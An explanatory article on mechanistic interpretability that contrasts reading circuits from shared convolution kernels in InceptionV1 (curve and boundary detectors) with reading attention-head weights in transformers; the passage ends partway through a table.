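# Reading circuits from weights: shared convolution kernels compared with attention

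## How convolution and attention pass information between positions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by taking apart the arithmetic inside it. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions on two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input, such as a photograph or a sentence, so they change with the input.

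Both activations and weights can serve as evidence. A researcher who records activations runs the network on a set of inputs and notes which parts respond to what, sometimes overwriting a value midway to see how the output changes. Her findings hold for the inputs she tried. A researcher who reads weights examines the connection between two parts of the network without running any input, and hopes to conclude something that holds for every input. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare this to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as its machine instructions. They are also surprised that researchers so seldom study the weights. Neuroscientists would very much like to have such a complete record of the connection strengths in a brain, and people who study artificial networks already have one for theirs.

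Researchers first succeeded in reading the weights of image networks that use an operation called convolution. Language models use attention instead, and researchers who extended the programme to them came to rely much more on recorded activations. Convolution and attention both carry information from one position to another, where a position is a spot in an image or a place in a text. They store the rule for doing so in different places, and that difference explains much of what a reader can and cannot learn from the weights of each kind of network.

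### Features, circuits and two networks

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier layers as its inputs.

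A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to, such as a curved edge. Sometimes a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, rather than to a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call a set of features and the weighted connections between them a circuit. One of their examples is a neuron in the middle of an image network that responds to cars. Its weights connect it to wheel features at the bottom of its patch of the image and to window features at the top. Anyone who knows what those inputs stand for can see from the weights how the network recognises a car.

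The image network in that example is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs and described in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 categories. It has 22 layers with weights, and the layer sizes listed in the paper add up to about 6.8 million weights. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels. A channel holds the activations of the same neuron applied at every position of the image. The part of the network that circuit researchers call mixed3b has 480 channels, each a grid of 28 by 28.

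The text network is a transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. Language models such as GPT-3 keep the half of the design that generates text one step at a time. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original design). The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are ordinary layers of neurons. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using the same weights, so only attention carries information from one token to another. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary to predict the next token.

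### Convolution

A kernel connects one input channel to one output channel. In this example, each channel is a 28 by 28 grid of activations and the kernel is a 5 by 5 grid of weights. To compute the output at one position, the network centres the kernel on the same position in the input grid, multiplies each of the 25 weights by the activation underneath it, and adds up the products. It repeats this with the same 25 weights at every position in the grid. An output channel has one kernel for every input channel. The network adds their results position by position, adds a bias and applies the ReLU.

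Researchers call this reuse of one kernel at every position weight sharing. Each grid has 784 positions, so if every input position had its own weight to every output position, a single pair of channels would need 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. Connecting each output position only to the 25 inputs around it would reduce this to about 19,600, and sharing reduces it to 25. The kernel also stays the same size as the image grows, so on grids of 56 by 56 it would still have 25 weights, while full connection would need nearly ten million for each pair of channels.

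Convolutional networks share weights across positions for efficiency, but sharing also makes the weights easier for people to read. Voss and colleagues describe the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four dimensions: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. For any given pair of input and output channels, the weights form a small two-dimensional picture. A positive entry in its upper left corner means that activity in the input channel up and to the left of a position raises the output at that position, and a negative entry means that it lowers the output. This holds at every position in every possible input image.

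This economy limits how far a convolution can reach. A 5 by 5 kernel connects a position only to others at most two steps away, so information needs several layers to travel further. In InceptionV1, pooling layers help by periodically shrinking the grid. For a text of n tokens and a kernel that spans k of them, Vaswani and colleagues state that linking every pair of positions takes on the order of n/k ordinary convolutional layers, while a single attention layer links them all.

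### Attention

An attention layer consists of several heads, eight in the original design, that work in parallel, each adding its result to the residual stream. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and uses them in two stages. The first stage determines how much information each position takes from each other position, and the second determines what information it takes.

The head multiplies x_i, the residual stream vector at position i, by W_Q to get a query, and it multiplies the vector x_j at every position j by W_K to get a key. In the original design, queries and keys are 64 numbers long. The head scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of the query at i and the key at j, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The softmax function then converts the scores for position i into positive shares that add up to one,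 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The share that position i takes from position j is A_ij, and the full table A is the attention pattern. When the share is large, researchers say that i attends to j. Language models also apply a mask, which sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity and so their shares to zero, because the prediction of a token may not depend on that token or on anything after it.

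Once the attention pattern is fixed, the head multiplies the vector at each position by W_V to get a value. It adds up the values, weighted by that pattern, and multiplies the sum by W_O, which brings it back to the length of a residual stream vector.

Queries, keys and values are convenient for fast computation and rather in the way for understanding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore multiplied the matrices together and wrote the same calculation without them:

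score of the pair (i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output at i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The raised T marks a transposed matrix or vector, with rows and columns swapped. W_QK defines the QK circuit, a bilinear map that takes two vectors, returns one number, and is linear in each vector. It scores which position attends to which. W_OV defines the OV circuit, a linear map that determines what the head writes at position i when i attends to j. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two circuits separate cleanly, so one can study where a head takes information from without studying what information it moves. In the original design, both matrices are 512 by 512, but the calculation passes through vectors of 64 numbers, so a head reads from and writes to only a small part of the residual stream.

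These formulas leave out two details of real transformers. Vaswani and colleagues divide every score by the square root of the key length, which is 8 for keys of 64 numbers, to keep large scores from pushing the softmax to extremes where training stalls. We can ignore this constant factor because it can be absorbed into W_QK. Layer normalisation matters more because it rescales the vector before a layer reads it, by an amount that varies with the input. Elhage and colleagues fold the constant part of this operation into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a variable reweighting, so magnitudes read from W_QK or W_OV are exact only up to a factor that depends on the text.

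Like convolution, attention shares weights across positions. A head applies the same W_QK and W_OV at every position, so a longer text needs no new weights. For a passage of 1,000 tokens, the attention pattern has a million entries, and the head computes them all from the same weights. A convolution's kernel is stored in the model's weights, whereas an attention head computes a new pattern for each text.

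The score formula also has no term for the positions of i and j. If two earlier tokens and their vectors swapped places, the last position would receive the same result. A convolution depends on order because its kernel has a separate entry for each relative position. Transformers need another way to represent order, so Vaswani and colleagues added to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that depends on the token's position. They chose these functions because the pattern a fixed number of steps away is a linear function of the current one, which they expected would make it easy for a head to attend by relative position. Some heads in trained models do this, including those Elhage and colleagues describe that almost always attend to the previous token, wherever they are in the text.

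### One form for both

A head that always attends to the previous token behaves like one entry of a convolution kernel. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe both attention and convolution with a common formula that uses the tensor product, written ⊗. A layer's activations can be arranged in a table with one row for each position and one column for each number in a position's vector (or, in an image network, for each channel). In the operation A ⊗ W, the matrix A mixes rows, so that each position receives a blend of the vectors at other positions. The matrix W transforms each row separately, in the same way at every position. Applying A and W in either order gives the same result.

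In this notation a convolution, before its bias and ReLU, is

Σ_v (A^v ⊗ W_v) x, with every A^v fixed,

and an attention layer is

Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) x, with A^h = softmax(xᵀ W_QK^h x).

The sum for convolution runs over offsets v, such as "one step left" or "two steps up and one right". A 5 by 5 kernel has 25 of them. The matrix A^v moves information by the offset v. The row for each position has a single 1, in the column of the position that lies v away, and zeros elsewhere. For a text of three tokens and the offset "one step back", the second row has its 1 in the first column and the third row has its 1 in the second column. The matrix W_v holds one weight for every pairing of an input channel with an output channel. Collecting the entry for one such pairing from all 25 of these matrices gives a kernel, so kernels and the matrices W_v are different slices of the same four-dimensional array,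 the one that Voss and colleagues describe.

For attention, the sum is over heads, with W_OV^h in place of W_v and the pattern A^h in place of A^v. The input x appears twice, as what the head moves and inside the softmax that determines how the head moves it.

In a minimal example, each token carries a single number instead of a vector. A head has a score of 2 × x_i × x_j and an output map of 1, so it passes on whatever it attends to unchanged. The table shows what happens at the last of three positions for three inputs.

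| Input | Scores for the last position | Shares it takes from positions 1, 2, 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 4, 0, 8 | 0.018, 0.0003, 0.982 | 1.981 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 4, 0, 2 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 | 1.851 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 4, 4, 2 | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 1.937 |

On the input (1, 0, 2), the last position takes a share of 0.018 from the first position. On (2, 0, 1), it takes 0.867. The parameters are the same for both inputs, and so is the score for this pair of positions, which is 4 in every row. The share changes only because the last position's score with itself, which competes with that 4, drops from 8 to 2. Changing (2, 0, 1) to (2, 2, 1) keeps the first and last tokens the same but cuts the share to about half, because the middle token now takes more of the attention.

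By contrast, a one-dimensional kernel might have a weight of 0.5 for the position two steps back, 0 for the position one step back and 1 for the current position. At the last position, it returns 2.5 on (1, 0, 2) and 2 on (2, 0, 1). The first token is multiplied by 0.5 in both cases, and would be on any other input, because kernel weights, unlike attention shares, don't depend on the input.

W_QK and W_OV are as fixed as any kernel, so some statements about them hold for every input. In the example, the score is always twice the product of the two numbers, and the head always copies what it attends to. But these weights give a token's effect on the output only conditionally. The OV circuit gives the effect of a token if the head attends to it, and the QK circuit gives the token's score but not its share of the attention, which depends on every other token the head can attend to. A kernel's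 weights give the effect of an input without this condition. Elhage and colleagues note a related difficulty, that scores are not comparable between different query positions and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

One way around the condition is to freeze the attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment that runs the model twice, recording the patterns on the first run and using them as constants on the second. With frozen attention, the output of an attention-only model is a linear function of its tokens, and each head becomes very like a convolution with unusual offsets. However, this description is specific to the input used for the recording. With its pattern frozen on (1, 0, 2), the head in the example returns 1.018 at the last position of (2, 0, 1), while the real head returns 1.851.

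Heads that attend by fixed relative position avoid this problem, and a set of them can reproduce a convolution exactly. Elhage and colleagues note that earlier work on vision models explored this equivalence in depth. Some heads fall between these and the fully variable ones. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to the previous verb, which is not a fixed number of steps back but is still a kind of position. They suggest thinking of attention as a convolution with "dynamic, soft, possibly semantic positions". If so, one might line up the weights between two features head by head, as one lines up the entries of a kernel offset by offset. The analogy is weaker here because heads have no natural order in space. Laying out a kernel's weights by offset makes a curve visible among 25 numbers, but a reader has to find out what each head attends to before its weight means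 anything.

### Three barriers to reading hidden weights

Convolution removes one obstacle to reading weights but leaves others. Researchers had long visualized the first-layer weights of image networks, which connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Weights in the hidden layers, those between input and output, are harder to read. Voss and colleagues give three reasons: a weight can't be interpreted without understanding the neurons it connects, the interactions that matter may be indirect, and there are very many weights. All three also apply to transformers.

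Indirect interactions are common even in a network as orderly as InceptionV1. In mixed3b, the branch with 5 by 5 kernels first reduces the previous module's 256 channels to 32 with 1 by 1 kernels to save computation, then applies the larger kernels to produce 96 output channels. The 32 intermediate channels are crowded and hard to interpret, so researchers multiply the two sets of weights together and study the resulting 5 by 5 kernel between any of the 256 channels and any of the 96. Voss and colleagues call such products expanded weights, and compute them by taking gradients through the network with every nonlinear step ignored or replaced by the closest linear one. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their kernels skip one ReLU in this way. These kernels are a good guide only if the ReLU does not do anything important.

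Transformers have an equivalent in virtual weights, which Elhage and colleagues obtain by multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the product describes a real direct connection between the two layers, however far apart they are, and the only nonlinear step it ignores is the rescaling in layer normalisation. But this holds only for a path that stays at one token position. If the path runs through an attention head, the effect of the virtual weight again depends on where the head attends.

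The number of weights is another barrier. The 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b alone has 256 × 96 = 24,576 expanded kernels. Voss and colleagues mostly look at the largest weights of a neuron they have chosen to study, and they say they do not know how much the many small weights matter. As an alternative, they factor the weights to replace hundreds of channels with a few components. These often explain most of the variation, but a component can mix unrelated things, and it no longer corresponds to individual neurons and their ReLUs.

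Since then, the problem that has occupied researchers most is working out what the two ends of a weight represent. For InceptionV1 they used feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until it excites one neuron as strongly as possible. Voss and colleagues compare the resulting pictures to the variable names a programmer assigns to registers while decoding a program. The method works when a neuron has one meaning, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have several. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they checked that it does not just detect something these have in common. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the reader cannot tell which of them matter.

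The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Olah and colleagues use the car neuron from earlier as their example. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs instead of keeping a separate car neuron. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because later layers can still tell the two apart. The overlap is possible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. Superposition still has rival hypotheses, as Olah noted in a February 2023 comment on the follow-up work to the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

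The problem seems worse in language models than in image networks. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber those dimensions by 100 to 1, and everything they pass on has to go through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about MLP neurons than about attention heads, except for some neurons very near the start of the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

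Two tools for separating overlapping features have since become standard. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the model they are studying. It computes how strongly each feature in a large dictionary is present in an activation vector, then rebuilds the vector from those strengths. It is trained to rebuild accurately while keeping most features at zero, so each vector becomes a sum of a few entries that a person can often name. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore stand in for the layer, with features in place of polysemantic neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, uses a transcoder with 4,096 features in a small model whose residual stream has 256 dimensions.

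Transcoders and sparse autoencoders both leave an error because the vector they predict or rebuild never quite matches the real one. Training them also requires recorded activations, so a reading of the weights between their features depends on more than the weights, even when it uses no particular prompt. Naming the features does not remove the overlap from the connections between them. The same note argues that thousands of features communicating through a few hundred dimensions will have virtual weights between them that serve no purpose or do harm. The largest weight out of a feature may be one of these, and its size would not reveal that it is.

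## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: an algorithm read from convolution kernels

Ten neurons in mixed3b respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each prefers a different orientation, and together they cover most of the circle. They became a test case in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that Olah, Cammarata, Voss and others published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) say they chose these neurons because researchers disagree over whether neurons really track properties that a person can name. Most accept that first-layer neurons detect edges, but many doubt claims about eye or car detectors. Curves are slightly more complex than edges and easy to draw artificially. The neurons are also only a few convolutional layers from the pixels, so a researcher can follow every connection back to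 the image.

### From 6,400 weights to a few pictures

In the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3b, a neuron has one expanded kernel for each of the previous module's 256 channels, which makes 256 × 25 = 6,400 weights. To read them, the researchers pick out the input channels with the largest weights to the neuron under study. They draw each of those kernels as a 5 by 5 grid of squares, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative ones. They place a feature visualisation of the input neuron beside the grid and one of the output neuron above it. The finished picture shows how the input neuron's activity at each position raises or lowers the output neuron's response.

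A neuron with a dozen important inputs needs a dozen such grids. The researchers set them side by side in the same format, a layout called small multiples. For connections between two families of related neurons, they arrange the grids in a table, with one family along the rows and the other along the columns, so that patterns across a whole family are easy to see.

A different method takes in all 256 input channels at once. It approximates the weights into a neuron by three components:

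W(x, y, c) ≈ S₁(x, y) F₁(c) + S₂(x, y) F₂(c) + S₃(x, y) F₃(c)

Here x and y give the relative position and c the input channel. Each F mixes the input channels in fixed proportions, and each S is a 5 by 5 map of where that mixture matters. A program can display the three maps as the red, green and blue of one small colour picture, which shows 75 numbers instead of 6,400. The method is a one-sided variant of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which splits a table of numbers into two smaller tables with no negative entries. Because weights can be negative, the one-sided variant allows negative entries in one of the two tables.

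Voss and colleagues recommend this picture as a quick check that a layer has learned some spatial structure. It also revealed a regularity they call weight banding. In networks that end by averaging each channel over the whole image, nearly all the weights in the last few layers form horizontal bands. But the colours aren't labelled with what they stand for, so the picture shows little about what a neuron does. One remedy is to run feature visualisation on the recipes, which the researchers did for six neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth surface on the other. Two recipes, one of fine-texture neurons and one of smooth-surface neurons, made up much of the input to all six.

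### An arc made of smaller arcs

The largest weights into a curve detector come mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before, mixed3a. Olah and colleagues focus on the connection from an early curve detector to a late one with the same orientation. Its positive weights lie along the curve the late neuron detects, and small negative or zero weights surround them. The table gives a made-up kernel of this kind for a late neuron that detects an arch.

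| | 2 left | 1 left | centre | 1 right | 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 up | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| centre | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 down | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the early detector has activation 1 at the seven positions with positive weights and 0 elsewhere. The kernel then adds 22 to the late neuron's sum. If the seven activations form the same arch upside down, the kernel adds only 3. So the late neuron responds strongly when small arcs line up along a larger arc. Olah and colleagues describe the neuron as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

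Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, so they lower the response. When two detectors have similar but not identical orientations, the positive weights between them are often stronger on the side of the arc where their orientations match more closely. This makes sense because a curve's direction changes from one end to the other.

Elhage and colleagues remark that the same 25 numbers would be much harder to understand if they were unorganised. Shuffling the weights and activations in the same way would still give the same sum. The inputs to an ordinary fully connected layer are numbered arbitrarily, but the index of a weight in a kernel is a displacement in the image, so neighbouring weights refer to neighbouring places and an arc in the weights corresponds to an arc in the picture.

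Weight sharing also makes the inputs easier to interpret. The previous layer is a convolution too, so the 25 inputs are the same early detector at 25 positions, and one label covers them all. Without sharing, they would be 25 separate neurons, and a researcher would have to establish what each one detects before interpreting the arc.

### Checking the labels

This reading of the weights depends on the neurons being labelled correctly. Many of the images that most excite neuron 379, one of the ten, are pictures of clocks, so a careless observer might have called it a clock detector and interpreted its weights accordingly. *Curve Detectors* tests the curve-detector label with several experiments. One traces the neuron's response back through its weights, and the others use only its behaviour.

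Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how neuron 379 had responded to them. His categories were curves at roughly the right orientation, imperfect curves, patches with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The sample included equal numbers from each activation band, because the neuron fires in only 11% of cases and strong responses are rare. The categories separated cleanly by activation. Strong responses went with good curves, weak ones with curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative sums (before the ReLU) with curves of the wrong orientation.

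The result is less clear after accounting for how often each level of activation occurs, because most of the patches that Cammarata labelled as curves would then fall in the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. He and his colleagues attributed this partly to labelling error and partly to the rarity of clear curves. As a fairer measure, they weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output. Curves and imperfect curves then made up 55% of the total.

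The researchers examined the other 45% using the fact that a neuron's sum before the ReLU is linear in the previous layer's activations, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives that input's exact contribution. When they turned these contributions into pictures, they found that many supposedly unrelated patches contained faint curves that the labeller had missed, and they suggest that the neuron detects curves better than a person does. They may be right, but the evidence is partly circular, because the pictures come from the neuron's own curve-shaped weights and might show curve fragments in a noisy patch too.

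Drawn images avoid the problem because whoever draws a curve knows its orientation and radius. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves across a range of both and recorded the responses. The best drawings raised a neuron's response up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and changes of colour or filling made little difference. To check that the neurons were not just detecting lines at the matching orientation, the researchers also drew sharp corners and rounded them step by step. A corner excited a neuron when one of its sides lay along the tangent of the neuron's preferred curve, and the response rose as the corner became rounder.

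A tuning curve, a tool borrowed from visual neuroscience, plots a neuron's response against one property of the stimulus. To plot response against orientation, the researchers rotated photographs that excite one of the ten curve detectors. As the photographs turned, that neuron's response fell smoothly and the response of the neuron with the next orientation rose. The plots also show gaps between the neurons' preferred orientations, especially near the top of the circle. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations, partly fill these gaps.

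Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move a curve detector's response by several standard deviations, which suggests that carefully chosen pixel changes could move it much further. The detectors also respond a little to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers saw this "combing" in many networks and offer several explanations, without clearly favoring any. One is that many curved objects have such lines, as wheels have spokes and clocks have markings. Another is that combing is a side effect of a convenient shortcut in the wiring.

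### One kernel for a family of neurons

The ten curve detectors are rotated versions of one another, and so are their weights. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the mathematical term equivariance for this. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

If x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' responses and g is a rotation by a tenth of a turn, then f(gx) ≈ gf(x), where g on the right moves each response one place along the list. Convolution has the same property for shifts, since shifting the image shifts the grid of activations with it, ignoring pooling. The network's designers built in the shift symmetry, but the rotation symmetry came out of training and is only approximate.

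In the weights, the symmetry means that the connection between two neurons depends on their relative orientation. If T turns both an early neuron a and a late neuron b by the same angle, then

W(a → b) ≈ W(T(a) → T(b))

with the picture inside the kernel turning as well. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four late curve detectors a quarter turn apart, which have 16 kernels between them. The four that join detectors of the same orientation are one excitatory arc in four positions, and the four that join opposite orientations are one inhibitory arc in four positions. Two readings therefore cover eight kernels. Over the curve circuit as a whole, symmetry reduces what a reader has to understand by a factor of about 50. The researchers chose these four for their clean weights and even spacing, however. A 5 by 5 grid maps exactly onto itself only under quarter turns, so kernels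 at other angles can be rotated copies only roughly.

Elsewhere in the network, neurons for lines and for texture boundaries also come in rotated sets, and colour neurons come in sets that differ by hue. In the middle layers, neurons come in left-right mirrored pairs instead of rotated sets, such as one neuron for dog snouts pointing left and another for snouts pointing right. One might expect this, since dogs in photographs can face either way but are seldom upside down.

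The researchers worried that people doing qualitative research can easily fool themselves, so they checked their judgement by training another network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which they forced half the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they didn't try to tune it, but it still developed curve detectors and counterparts of several other rotated families in mixed3b. They regard this as a prediction that came true.

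A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why training might produce such copies. It concerns a network whose output transforms correctly when its input does. In the simplest case, the output stays the same when the image is rotated. Rotating the image is equivalent to rotating the first layer's kernels instead, so the network with rotated kernels computes the same function as the original. The theorem also assumes that the weights are identifiable, which means roughly that two sets of weights compute the same function only if one is a relabelling of the other, for instance with the neurons in a different order. The rotated kernels must then be the original kernels in a new order, so the layer must already contain rotated copies. A similar argument covers the later layers.

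InceptionV1 does not meet the theorem's conditions. It uses ReLUs, for which identifiability is a well-known open problem, and its training did not require it to give a photograph the same scores when turned upside down. The theorem therefore makes the rotated families less surprising, but it does not prove that this network had to have them.

### A curve detector written by hand

A researcher can find an arc of positive weights convincing and still be wrong about how much of the neuron's behaviour it explains. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the curve neurons by trying to rebuild them in *Curve Circuits*, their second article on the subject. They describe an "artificial artificial neural network" whose weights come from a person's account of the algorithm, with no training.

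Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, around 50,000 parameters in all. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) calls this a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without copying the original.

The design follows the steps that the researchers had read from InceptionV1. The first layer consists of Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle. These combine into crude line detectors, which combine into detectors for proper lines and small curves, which in turn combine into the final curve detectors. At each step, as in the table above, a neuron has positive weights from similar shapes that lie along its own outline. Each kind of neuron appears in a set of rotated copies, so a short program can generate thousands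 of weights from a few templates.

The researchers compared the two networks by showing them the same drawn curves over a range of orientations and radii. They wrote that the hand-written neurons "approximate the natural ones". Olah and colleagues had earlier listed this test among seven arguments for curve detectors, saying that the artificial weights "significantly mimic" the originals.

The hand-written detectors are stronger evidence than a picture of an arc, because a wrong or incomplete algorithm could easily have failed to detect curves. They show that the steps the researchers described are enough to produce responses of roughly the right form to simple drawings. They don't show how the trained neurons behave on photographs, where colour and texture matter. The hand-written detectors lack the originals' robustness to both, so the hand-written account leaves out whatever weights provide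 that robustness in InceptionV1.

Olah and colleagues say they saw no sign in the circuit of a second cause that would make the neurons fire, but they do not understand the role of many of the smaller weights. The hand-written network cannot show what those weights do. If it matches InceptionV1 on drawn curves without them, they matter little for those curves but could still matter for other images.

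Researchers can also test a claim about a circuit by changing the trained network's weights and checking whether the result matches the prediction. Olah and colleagues argue that such tests are what make claims about circuits falsifiable. In an example from Olah's slides, removing a neuron for right-facing heads and necks in a later part of InceptionV1 caused the network to misclassify right-facing animals.

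### What convolution contributed, and what it did not

Without weight sharing, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b would be 7,840 neurons, ten for each of the 784 positions in the grid. Each would have its own weights, and training would not guarantee that the weights matched across positions. Fully connected networks trained on images learn the same edge detectors repeatedly at different positions. A researcher would have to find and check these copies, as the Circuits researchers had to do for the rotated ones. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues call the absence of such copies one of the biggest and least discussed advantages they have over neuroscientists, and a key reason a systematic understanding of InceptionV1 is plausible.

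Researchers have understood some layers of InceptionV1 better than others, and weight sharing cannot explain the difference because every convolutional layer shares its weights. In 2020, Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the 1,056 neurons in early vision, the first five layers. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the group understood roughly a quarter of the remaining neurons. Later neurons respond to more complicated things and are more often polysemantic, and the group had also spent more of its time on the early layers.

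The curve detectors were favourable in all these respects. They are close to the input pixels, and as far as the researchers could tell, each represents a single feature.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week for the curve family and spent months on it. Some of that time went into tools that others could reuse. They say that they understood the basics at first glance, from feature visualisations and example images that the OpenAI Microscope website can show in seconds. Checking whether that first impression was right took the most work. Feature visualisation runs automatically, but a person still had to decide which neurons formed a family, judge what the pictures had in common and work out a description of the algorithm precise enough to program.

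### Other networks and later tools

All of this describes one network from 2014. The researchers also reported curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, a residual network, and networks trained to recognise places instead of objects, but they called this evidence anecdotal. It also concerns the neurons more than the circuits. Showing that the algorithm is general would require finding the same pattern of weights between the same features in several networks. Olah and colleagues described this as the proper test but had not yet done it.

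Later work on InceptionV1 mostly introduced new ways of defining features. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the network's five early layers and found curve features at orientations that the ten curve detector neurons don't cover. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies how the network's parallel branches specialize, and lists automated interpretation, in which software proposes descriptions of features, as a future step. Neither sparse autoencoders nor software that describes features would automate the whole procedure the Circuits researchers followed, which was to label the neurons, read the kernels, and build a working copy.

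*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether ten separate neurons are the right units to start from. It uses block-sparse featurizers, which resemble sparse autoencoders but can give a single feature several dimensions rather than one. Orientation suits such a feature because it is circular, and a circle needs at least two dimensions. On InceptionV1's curves, one block stayed active at every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle, while individual neurons and ordinary sparse autoencoder features each covered only part of it.

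The block also explains an oddity in the earlier work, that some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn. The pair cos θ and sin θ, which can describe a direction θ, repeats after a full turn, while the pair cos 2θ and sin 2θ repeats after half a turn. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, the block also contains this second pair, and these families take their values from it.

If that is right, the ten kernels in a row of small multiples are samples from one smooth relation between early and late orientation. A block-based description would replace the single weight at each offset with a small matrix describing how the circle of orientations in one layer maps onto the circle in the next. The featurizer learns its blocks from recorded activations, so this kind of reading would begin with data about the network's behavior, as the original reading did when the researchers checked their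 labels against photographs.

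## Boundary detectors in InceptionV1: where convolution weights mislead

Neuron 345 in mixed3b responds to vertical boundaries between objects. It is in the same layer as the curve detectors, and the network also reuses its kernels at every position. Its weights are fairly easy to read one layer at a time. But multiplying the weights of two layers to see which textures drive the neuron gives values close to zero for textures that affect it strongly. Weight sharing doesn't prevent this error, which comes from ignoring the ReLUs between the layers.

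### How the network detects a boundary

Neuron 345 gets part of its input from the fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the previous layer, that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth surfaces on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), another article in the Circuits thread, calls fine texture "high frequency" because its brightness changes over short distances. These detectors often fire where an object in focus meets a blurred background, as with the small feathers on a hummingbird's head.

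The fine-texture and smooth-surface clusters that feed these detectors lie in conv2d2, one layer further back. Where a detector has positive weights from one cluster, it has negative weights from the other. The same two clusters serve detectors of every orientation. The researchers checked the labels by drawing patches of a single frequency, and the two mixtures of neurons responded to frequency but mostly not to orientation. They also found such detectors, built from the same two kinds of input, in AlexNet and a residual network.

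An object can be more or less textured than its background, so a boundary detector should respond to both cases. Neuron 345 has strong positive weights, along a vertical line, from detectors for fine texture on the left and from detectors for fine texture on the right. Edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines also excite it. Other boundary detectors in the layer work similarly. According to *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (2020), they respond to a change in colour or frequency and largely ignore its direction.

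### Why the weights cancel

A neuron with two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let H be the amount of fine texture on the left of a vertical line, and L the amount of smooth surface in the same place. One detector computes ReLU(H − L) and fires when the left side is textured. Another computes ReLU(L − H) and fires when the left side is smooth. The boundary neuron adds them:

B = ReLU(H − L) + ReLU(L − H)

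Expanded weights leave out the ReLUs, so (H − L) + (L − H) = 0 for any H and L. For H = 3 and L = 1, the true output is ReLU(2) + ReLU(−2) = 2, but the expanded weights give 0.

| H | L | Textured-left detector | Smooth-left detector | True output | Linearised prediction | Change in true output if H rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
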